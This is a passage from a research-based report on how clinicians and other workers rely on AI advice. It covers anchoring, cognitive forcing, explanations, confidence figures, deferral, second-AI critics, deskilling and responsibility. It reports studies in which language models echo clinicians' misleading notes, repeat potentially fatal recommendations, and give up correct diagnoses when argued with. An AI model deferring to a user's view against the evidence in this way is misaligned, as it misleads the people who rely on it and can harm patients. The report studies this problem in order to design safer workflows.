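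The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the physician-first group 82%. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.7 points in favour of physician-first to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. But the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient.

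The 75% score for physicians without AI comes from the first answers of the physician-first group, so some of that group's improvement may come from looking at the case a second time. After seeing the advice, physicians improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

The AI alone scored 87%, so anchoring on its answers would usually have helped. Anchoring is riskier when the AI raises many false alarms. A Duke University team tested software that finds subtle swelling and bleeding on brain scans, and described the results in Time. The software helped expert radiologists find both but often mistook harmless blurs for something dangerous, so the team advised radiologists to read the scan carefully before using the software.

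Whether people should see the advice before or after forming their own answer probably depends on the task. When the hard part is thinking of possibilities, as in an unusual diagnosis, early suggestions can help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. When the question is narrow and the person already has the evidence, answering first takes little extra effort and protects them from anchoring on wrong advice.

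Either order can fail. When the AI answers first, a warning sign is that people's final answers almost never differ from the AI's, even when the AI is wrong. When the person answers first, they may start entering a hurried guess or "unclear" because they know the AI's answer will appear in a moment.

### Keeping the AI's opinion independent

In the physician-first group, the AI could see the physician's answers when it gave its own. Its instructions, quoted in the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), were to analyse the case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". Everett and colleagues compared the AI's diagnoses in 29 cases from each group with those physicians had made alone. The AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had not. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that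 the instruction often failed.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how clinicians' notes affect AI diagnoses, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model diagnosed a case alone, then with notes from an expert whose list included the right diagnosis, and then with misleading notes that left it out. The expert notes made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to list the right diagnosis, partly because they could copy it. The misleading notes made them 5.4 points less likely to list it. The drop was largest for GPT-4o, at 29.8 points, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

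The misleading notes also recommended harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 attempts, and Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting repeated 11%. Newer models may do better, but a model that resists a clinician's mistakes can also resist valid corrections. When Lopez and colleagues argued with the models, GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one every time, but it also switched from a right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering gave up right diagnoses only 6–7% of the time, but corrected wrong ones only 26–28% of the time.

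A doctor who writes "probably atrial fibrillation" and then asks an LLM for its opinion may therefore get the same guess back, with reasons to support it. To keep the AI's answer independent, the software can give it the patient's data without the doctor's opinion, and hide its answer until the doctor has recorded their own. Everett and colleagues' trial did not test this arrangement.

If the AI's input has to include the clinician's reasoning, adding a sentence saying that the clinician is unsure can help. In tests on three models, this recovered the correct diagnoses that the models had missed because of misleading notes, and kept the benefit of expert notes. It didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal suggestions. A hospital can check its own system by running the same cases with and without the clinician's opinion and comparing the answers.

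### Making people think before they accept

Some designs interrupt a person who would otherwise accept advice automatically. Researchers call them cognitive forcing functions. Medicine and aviation used them before AI designers did, as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment with AI. In it, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

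| | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people who saw wrong advice still did much worse than people who saw no advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly.

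Forcing barely changed overall accuracy, so people must have lost accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in those cases was

$$\frac{0.57 - 0.25 \times 0.27}{0.75} \approx 67\% \quad \text{with forcing, and} \quad \frac{0.56 - 0.25 \times 0.08}{0.75} \approx 72\% \quad \text{without it}$$

Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If *e* is the share of advice that is wrong, forcing improves overall accuracy only when 19*e* > 5(1 − *e*), which means *e* must be above about 21%. If the effects were the same with an AI that is wrong in 4% of cases, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded averages, but it is a good reason not to add forcing to every decision. Forcing makes more sense where following wrong advice would do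 far more harm than rejecting right advice.

Later tests give mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would change if a step were different, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase the mental effort people reported. Asking both questions didn't improve on this.

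*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot designs, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who dislike effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that most of the significant improvements came from people who enjoy such thinking. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that people give LLMs, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and warns of alert fatigue, in which physicians who see too many warnings stop paying attention.

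User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether forcing works. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study thought the "what if" question was more helpful, and in Buçinca and colleagues' study, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked least. Identical reasons pasted into every case and answers that take only a second or two are better signs that forcing is failing.

### Explanations

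Early research on explanations was discouraging. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and that pictures showing what had influenced the AI did not solve the problem (summarised in *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026). Five other experiments with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This supports Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps by making an answer easier to check.

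Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the format of an LLM's argument for a diagnosis matters. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or its step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
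|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists who saw only a diagnosis resisted wrong ones about as well. Some of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That restriction excluded many of the cases where advice could make the most difference.

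The list of five is more worrying. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete and discourages people from considering anything else. The size of the effect is uncertain, because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, and its step-by-step reasoning was wrong in only four of the 20 cases. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

A step-by-step explanation can also be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable and persuasive explanation may not match the model's actual decision process. This mismatch matters most when someone later investigates an error. To see whether an explanation helps with the decision itself, a designer should check whether it makes people accept more correct advice without accepting more wrong advice. If both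 increase, the explanation is only making the AI more persuasive.

### Source evidence

The system can show the evidence behind its answer instead of explaining the answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. For each claim, they could use the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. Everyone could open two source documents on the same screen. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain.

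People said they relied on the documents more than on anything else. They followed the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and neither kind of explanation changed this significantly. But explanations made people read less. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who saw one. An explanation can therefore replace the checking it was meant to help with.

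Because every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions. But it suggests that people will read evidence if it is close at hand. In this experiment, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with the 10–28% who clicked on links to outside sources in earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite. An organisation can use its logs to count approvals in which nobody opened the evidence.

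Opening a document doesn't guarantee that people check the advice well. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. In Warren and colleagues' study, where the names of the sources had been removed, some participants judged a document's credibility by whether it contained statistics. A useful display would give the source's name and date, and show the relevant passage with enough surrounding text for readers to see whether it supports the claim.

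Chat windows make this harder, because earlier information scrolls out of sight. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts and tables among 134 industrial decision-makers. The chatbot took less mental effort and was faster on simpler tasks, but these advantages shrank as tasks became more complex. Neither display was consistently more accurate. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the two, so that people can ask a question in words and check the answer against a chart that stays on the screen.

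### Stated confidence

A confidence figure could help people decide which outputs to check most carefully. For this to work, the figure has to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the outputs marked "90% confident" are right. But people respond to the figure even when it isn't calibrated. Warren and colleagues' participants used 63% of verdicts with high stated certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, even though the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels.

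Even telling people when the AI is uncertain may not be enough to improve their decisions. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain did not perform significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. AI advice can also affect people's confidence in themselves. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the software than without it, but their confidence didn't follow the software's accuracy.

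Before showing an AI's confidence figures, an organisation should compare them with results from its own cases. It needs a reasonable number of cases at each confidence level, since 100 outputs marked 90% give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. It should also check important groups of patients or customers separately, because a figure can be right on average but wrong for one group. If high-confidence errors are common, leaving the figure out is safer.

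### Dividing the work and deferring cases

A person and an AI can handle different parts of the work instead of both judging the same thing, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that results were better when they did. For example, the AI can find documents or make measurements, and the person can interpret them. Dividing the work also gives the person something smaller to check. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were better able to verify and steer a data analysis when the AI divided it into goals and assumptions they could edit.

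Another way to divide the work is deferral, in which the AI handles the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. Everett and colleagues describe a breast-cancer pathology study in which researchers trained an AI to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest and to identify which cases to refer to them.

Suppose an AI is right in 98% of the 800 cases where it is confident and 70% of the 200 where it is not. Alone, it gets 784 + 140 = 924 of the 1,000 right. If a person takes over the 200 uncertain cases and is right in 80% of them, the total rises to 784 + 160 = 944, and the person reviews only a fifth of the cases. But if the person is right in only 65%, the total falls to 914. This could easily happen, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too, as the Chinese pathology trial showed. The person's accuracy therefore has to be measured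 on the deferred cases, since their average over all cases will probably be too high.

Deferral also automates the 800 confident cases, so nobody will look for the 16 errors they contain in this example. An organisation that needs a person to judge every case can't use this design, though it can still use the AI's uncertainty to decide which cases get more time or a second reader. An organisation that does use deferral should have people review a random sample of the confident cases without seeing the AI's answer. A rising error rate in that sample would mean the AI is deciding cases it should pass on.

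### A second AI as critic

A second AI can review the first one's output before a person sees it. The value of its agreement depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. For a yes-or-no question, the odds that the first AI is right, once the second has agreed with it, are

$$\frac{P(\text{first right})}{P(\text{first wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first right})}{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first wrong})}$$

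Suppose each AI is right in 90% of cases. If their errors are independent, the odds that an answer they agree on is right are 9 × 0.9/0.1 = 81 to 1, so about one agreed answer in 82 is wrong. If the second AI shares half of the first's errors, the odds fall to 9 × 0.944/0.5 = 17 to 1, and one agreed answer in 18 is wrong. If it shares all of them, agreement adds nothing. For the same reason, an AI that has read the doctor's opinion is poor confirmation of it.

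Two models can make the same errors because their developers trained them on similar text or because both receive the same faulty record. Using a different company's model may reduce errors from similar training, but only separate evidence solves the problem of a faulty record. A second AI given the outdated file on the school in Minab, for example, would probably have approved the target too.

Running one model repeatedly has a similar limit. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, the models then repeated 5% of the potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32%, and the filter kept 73% of the helpful steps. The filter removes mistakes that vary from run to run, but not the ones a model makes consistently. GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal suggestions.

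Bokov and colleagues had models play several medical specialists who discussed a case and wrote a joint report. The joint reports scored higher than a single specialist's opinion, including on factual grounding and coherence. But in each discussion the same model played every specialist, and another AI, calibrated against physicians' ratings, scored the results. The improvement may also come from the extra computing. Bokov and colleagues cite a comparison in which systems of several AI agents were only moderately more accurate than single models, but used over ten times as much text and took more than twice as long. They also cite evidence that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view.

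A critic, meaning a second AI that checks the first, is probably most useful when it answers without seeing the first AI's answer and then points to specific evidence for any disagreement. An organisation can test it on past outputs with known errors. Suppose 40 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the critic objects to half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It will raise 68 objections, 20 of them justified. Reviewers will have a much shorter list to check, but the critic will have approved the other 20 errors. If the display labels approved outputs "verified", people may check them less carefully than they would have without a critic.

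### A workflow for one prescription

Take again the doctor deciding whether to prescribe a blood thinner after an electrocardiogram. For a patient who doesn't need immediate treatment, a hospital could arrange the decision like this:

1. The doctor reads the trace and records "atrial fibrillation", "no atrial fibrillation" or "unclear" before the software's reading appears. The question is narrow and the evidence is on the screen, so a first answer costs little time. The possible advantage of seeing the AI first in Everett and colleagues' trial came from open-ended diagnosis, where suggestions can add ideas.
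2. The software reads the trace without access to the doctor's answer. Lopez and colleagues' results make this essential if the hospital uses an LLM that can also read the doctor's notes.
3. The software's reading appears beside the full trace, with the relevant beats marked. Marks are quick to check, while a written argument might discourage the doctor from looking at the trace, as explanations did in Warren and colleagues' experiment. The hospital leaves out the confidence figure until it has checked the figure on its own patients.
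4. If the two readings differ, or the doctor has answered "unclear", a cardiologist reads the trace without seeing either answer. The hospital uses a cardiologist here instead of a second AI because another program might share the first one's errors.
5. Before prescribing, the doctor notes which features of the trace show atrial fibrillation. This resembles the question about assumptions that worked for Ghosh and colleagues, though they tested it on writing tasks. The hospital asks only when a prescription would follow, because forcing can also make people reject right advice.

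The earlier example gives a rough idea of the benefit. Out of 100 patients, the doctor and the software were both right in 63 cases, both wrong in 3, and disagreed in the other 34. If the doctor settled the disagreements alone and responded to advice like the average person in the experiments, about 78 diagnoses would be right. If a cardiologist settled them instead and was right 95% of the time, the total would be 63 + 0.95 × 34, or about 95. To beat the software's 90 correct diagnoses, the cardiologist would need to be right in more than 27 of the 34 disagreements, or 79%.

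The gain depends on keeping the readings independent. Suppose the software had access to the doctor's answer and adopted it in a third of the 27 cases where only the software would have been right. The doctor and the software would then agree on nine more wrong diagnoses, which would never reach the cardiologist. Even with independent readings, the 3 shared errors would go unnoticed, so the cardiologist should also read a random sample of the traces on which the doctor and the software agree. In total, the cardiologist would have to do at least 34 extra readings for every 100 patients. A hospital without the staff for this could refer only the disagreements in which a mistake would do the most harm.

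## Keeping the skills that checking needs

Any workflow in which people check an AI depends on them keeping the skills to do so. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to undermine such skills. Engineers automate the routine work and leave operators the tasks they could not automate, including rare and difficult interventions. Without routine work to practise on, the operators are less prepared for these interventions. Bainbridge concluded that they need more training than before.

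Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to AI advice. The operators she described monitored a process that ran without them, while a doctor with a printed diagnosis still decides about every patient. How much practice the doctor gets at reading traces depends on the workflow. Reading each trace before seeing the printout gives regular practice, but a doctor who looks at the printout first may mostly just agree with it.

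In another respect, advice makes the problem worse. An alarm often alerts a plant operator to a fault, but wrong advice looks just like right advice, so the doctor needs skill even to notice the error. The doctor also gets little practice at catching errors. If the software is wrong in 4% of cases and a doctor reads ten traces a day, the doctor sees a wrong reading about twice a week, and usually nobody points it out.

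### Losing a skill, never learning it and not using it

A reviewer who misses an error may have lost the skill to catch it, may never have learned it, or may have it and not use it. Losing a skill through lack of practice is called deskilling. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "never-skilling" to describe what happens when trainees rely on AI before they have learned to reason through a case themselves. In the brain-aneurysm experiment, the inexperienced readers probably had the skill but didn't use it, since they did about as well as experts until the AI's false marks misled them.

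An organisation can tell these problems apart by testing people without AI. Someone who used to do well alone and no longer does has lost the skill and needs practice. A trainee who never reaches the usual standard needs teaching. Someone who does well alone but misses the same errors when using AI probably needs more time, or a workflow in which they answer before seeing the AI's advice.

### The colonoscopy studies

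The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting adenomas at the end of 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

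Other changes could explain some or all of this. The Hospitalist reported that colonoscopies were randomly assigned to use AI or not after it was introduced, but the comparison with the earlier period was not randomised. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose sharply after the AI was introduced. Busier doctors may find fewer growths. Allan Tucker, another AI professor quoted there, noted major changes in the endoscopy department.

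The results with AI also raise doubts. Doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, still below the rate before it was introduced, according to Healthcare in Europe (2025). Perhaps the AI made up for only half of the lost skill. That would be a poor result for this kind of software, which raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews. Alternatively, something else, such as a different mix of patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

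*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
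|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate of finding polyps after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the trial can't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp, which would take the rate from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI also made no measurable difference to these doctors while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little reason to lose skill. In the inexperienced group, three of the seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and normal progress during training could have hidden a loss.

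The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other colonoscopies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. They cite research in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. If that habit carried over to colonoscopies without AI, the Polish doctors may have known what an adenoma looks like but searched less thoroughly. They would still have the skill but not be using it, and the problem would last for as long as a hospital kept its AI on.

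In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection without AI did not decline either. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve anyway over such a long period, which makes any harm from AI harder to see.

### Learning with AI at hand

The endoscopists in the Polish study had learned their job before the AI arrived. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested what happens when people learn with AI. In the study, 52 programmers were asked to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

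The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without.) The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on finding errors, the skill that matters most for checking code that an AI has written. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

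Scores within the AI group varied with how people used the assistant. The four people who had it write all their code averaged 39%, and the four who kept asking it to fix or check their work averaged 24%. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. These seven took about 22 minutes, compared with 19.5 for those who had it write all their code. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so keener programmers may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions and also have learned more.

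More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, so never-skilling can affect experienced professionals whenever their job requires something new. But the experiment took about an hour, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up later.

Other experiments had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 people in total. In the largest, people practised fractions with or without GPT-5, and the researchers then removed the AI without warning. People who had used it solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. Of the AI users, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. An earlier, smaller experiment found a gap of 17 percentage points, but its rules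 for excluding participants may have left more weak students in the AI group.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students with AI scored 89% on a coding task and those without it scored 69%. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of code, compared with 85% of the others. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. People asked more often when help cost them less.

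Results from programming courses are less worrying. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies with 1,069 students. Students who learned with AI did much better when they could also use it in the exam (*g* = 0.76). When the exam banned AI, there was no significant difference (*g* = −0.06, confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24). On an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that interval runs from 3.6 points worse to 2.4 points better. The near-zero average may combine gains for students who ask for explanations with losses for those who ask for answers. Students on a course also have weeks to practise in other ways, unlike participants in a one-hour experiment.

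Employers could easily fail to notice if newcomers were learning less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use mostly show how people apply skills they already have, and reveal little about whether newcomers are acquiring those skills. The paper claims only that existing data could not settle whether AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Critical thinking at work

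*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, offers evidence on whether people use the skills they have. It surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them, for example by setting clear goals or checking the output against other sources. The odds that they reported thinking critically halved with each additional point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, and rose by about 30% with each additional point of confidence in their own ability.

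The survey is weak evidence of deskilling because it recorded what people believed about their own thinking. It did not test how well they thought or whether this had changed. Not thinking hard about a task can also be sensible, and 55 participants said some of their tasks were too trivial to need hard thought.

Other reasons are more worrying. Forty-four participants said they lacked time, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. Fifty-eight found the output hard to inspect, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. Eleven said critical thinking wasn't part of their job, and one of them, who wrote marketing pages, left the checking to another team. Teaching people the subject might help some of the 58, but it won't give people more time to check.

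Citing Bainbridge, Lee and colleagues warn that people who think critically only when the stakes are high will get too little practice to do it well. This is plausible, but a single survey can't test it.

### Which skills can safely lapse

Earlier tools caused similar worries. Lee and colleagues mention that Socrates objected to writing and arithmetic teachers objected to calculators. Most adults now rarely do long division by hand, and little harm seems to have followed. For *Addressing Deskilling as a Result of Human-AI Augmentation in the Workplace*, Huseynova interviewed eight managers, researchers and other specialists. Most saw the loss of skills in manual labour and data entry as largely positive, because it frees people for more meaningful work.

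The comparison with calculators is limited because a calculator is so reliable that nobody needs to check each sum, and most mistakes come from what the user typed. An AI that is right 96% of the time gives no reliable sign of which 4% of its outputs are wrong. People can probably let a skill lapse if nobody needs it to spot errors and if, when the system is down, the work can wait or someone else can do it.

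One of Huseynova's interviewees, an AI strategist at a bank, instead sorted tasks by time and effort. Machines take over slow, easy tasks, and AI assists with quick, demanding ones. Huseynova lists developing a complex financial model among the demanding tasks. The scheme has no criterion for whether anyone will need the skill to check the result. An analyst who has stopped building models may struggle to notice when one leaves out a major cost.

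Shen and Tamkin write that overseeing AI-written code requires the ability to find errors, read code and understand the concepts behind it. Remembering exact syntax matters less. By the same reasoning, a doctor who checks electrocardiogram readings could probably stop measuring intervals by hand, but must still recognise an irregular rhythm and know what else can look like one. A lawyer can forget how to format a citation but needs to be able to tell whether a case supports an argument.

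Reviewers must also be able to do parts of the task themselves, because doing them is often the only way to notice what an AI has left out. Doing the task may also be how people learn to check such work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who wrote their own code were better at finding errors in other code.

### General training in AI

General courses explain how AI works and where it tends to fail. EU law includes a duty to support this kind of AI literacy, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on using AI safely. But the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken such a course, and wrong recommendations still misled them. A course can teach doctors that an AI makes mistakes, but they still need skill at reading traces to find a mistake on a trace.

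### Practice on the system's own errors

More specific training would give reviewers past outputs from the system they will use, some of them wrong, and tell them after each case whether their answer was right. A set of 40 outputs with 20 errors contains as many errors as 500 live cases at a 4% error rate. The set should also include plenty of correct outputs, or people may just learn to reject advice. A manager can check for this by measuring RAIR and RSR before and after the training to see whether their sum has risen.

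The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments in which feedback seemed to help people work with AI didn't test a training programme. Liu, Han and colleagues propose a similar exercise for medical students, who would look for flaws in an AI's list of diagnoses, some of which sound plausible but don't fit the patient's physiology.

### Regular work without AI

Regular work without AI is the most direct answer to Bainbridge's argument, but it may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors still performed many colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, yet their detection rate in those colonoscopies fell. If AI caused the fall, that amount of unaided work did not prevent it.

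Switching the AI off can also harm patients. If a hospital does so in 10% of colonoscopies and the AI raises detection by 14.4 percentage points, as in the randomised trial, doctors will miss adenomas in about 1.4 more of every 100 patients overall. If the AI raises detection by 2.9 points, the difference between Polish colonoscopies with and without AI, they will miss adenomas in about 0.3 more.

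In some tasks, people can practise unaided without giving up the AI's help. A doctor who records an answer before seeing the software's reading of a trace practises every time, and the patient still benefits from the software. This is harder in colonoscopy, where the AI marks growths during the examination, so doctors might have to practise on recorded videos. The colonoscopy studies tested neither approach.

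Working without AI also shows who still has the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Its results fit the idea that contests that ban AI admit people who use it alongside practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. Such tests need supervision. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and in another about 25% did despite explicit warnings.

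Another approach keeps the AI available but tells people how they are using it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 704 people practising fractions. Between problems, some participants saw how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. Their odds of asking for complete answers fell by 53%, and their odds of success on a later test without AI rose by 51%. Offering ten points for a right answer without AI but only one after a request for the full solution had no detectable effect. The feedback is promising for learners, but a professional with many cases waiting may ignore it.

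### Protected cases for trainees

One of Huseynova's interviewees suggests letting the AI handle easy cases so people can save their energy for hard ones. Trainees would then lose the easy cases they usually learn from. Liu, Han and colleagues recommend that medical students learn to reason about how diseases work before they rely on AI in clinics. They also describe a form of supervision in which junior doctors explain their own reasoning before seeing the AI's answer.

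The closest test comes from schools. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse in the exam. A version designed to guide students without giving full answers prevented the drop in exam performance. But Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, who cite this experiment, also cite research suggesting that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and that people may get around the restriction.

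Pedersen and colleagues recommend almost the opposite for endoscopy. They would give AI first to trainees and early-career doctors, because it helped inexperienced doctors most. But everyone in their trial had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies, so the results don't apply to beginners. A department could have trainees work without AI until they pass a supervised test, then give them AI and repeat the test some months later. An experienced colleague would need to watch the early cases to protect patients from trainees' mistakes.

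## Deciding who answers for the judgement

Even skilled reviewers with a good workflow will sometimes follow wrong advice, and someone then has to answer for the decision. An organisation should decide in advance who that is, because once a patient is harmed, everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

### Knowledge and control

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two conditions for holding a person morally responsible. The person must have known what they were doing and what might follow, or at least have been in a position to know. They must also have had enough control to act differently.

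Suppose a doctor prescribes a blood thinner because software wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, and the patient then bleeds. If the trace was on the screen and the doctor had ten minutes to read it, the doctor meets both conditions. Not knowing that the reading was wrong is a poor excuse, because the doctor could easily have found out by looking at the trace.

The answer changes if the doctor saw only the words "atrial fibrillation" in an electronic record. The doctor knew that the software sometimes makes mistakes, but not which readings were mistaken. Blame then depends on how hard it would have been to get the trace. If the trace was available but the clinic allowed two minutes per patient and penalised overrides, the doctor had little control. The manager who set those terms had more control and could have foreseen that doctors would stop checking. If the doctor studied the trace carefully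 and misread it as most competent colleagues would have, the doctor may not be to blame, but still has to explain what they did.

Following wrong advice can be the right decision. With the earlier figures, a doctor who can't tell the software's good readings from its bad ones will make 10 mistakes in 100 cases by always following it, compared with 30 by working alone. Whether the doctor deserves blame for one of those 10 mistakes depends on whether something about that patient should have made them doubt the software.

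It also helps to ask how many similar people would have made the same mistake. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, 78% of medical students missed the unsafe medicine when the software gave incorrect alerts. A mistake that common is better evidence of a problem with the set-up than of any one student's carelessness. The students still bear some responsibility, because they could have checked the alerts. But if an organisation disciplines one person for such a mistake and changes nothing else, the next person will probably repeat it.

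### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that for some machines, nobody meets both conditions. People traditionally hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible for what a machine does. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its original design, so its makers and operators may be unable, even in principle, to predict it. Matthias concluded that holding them responsible would then be unfair, and that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

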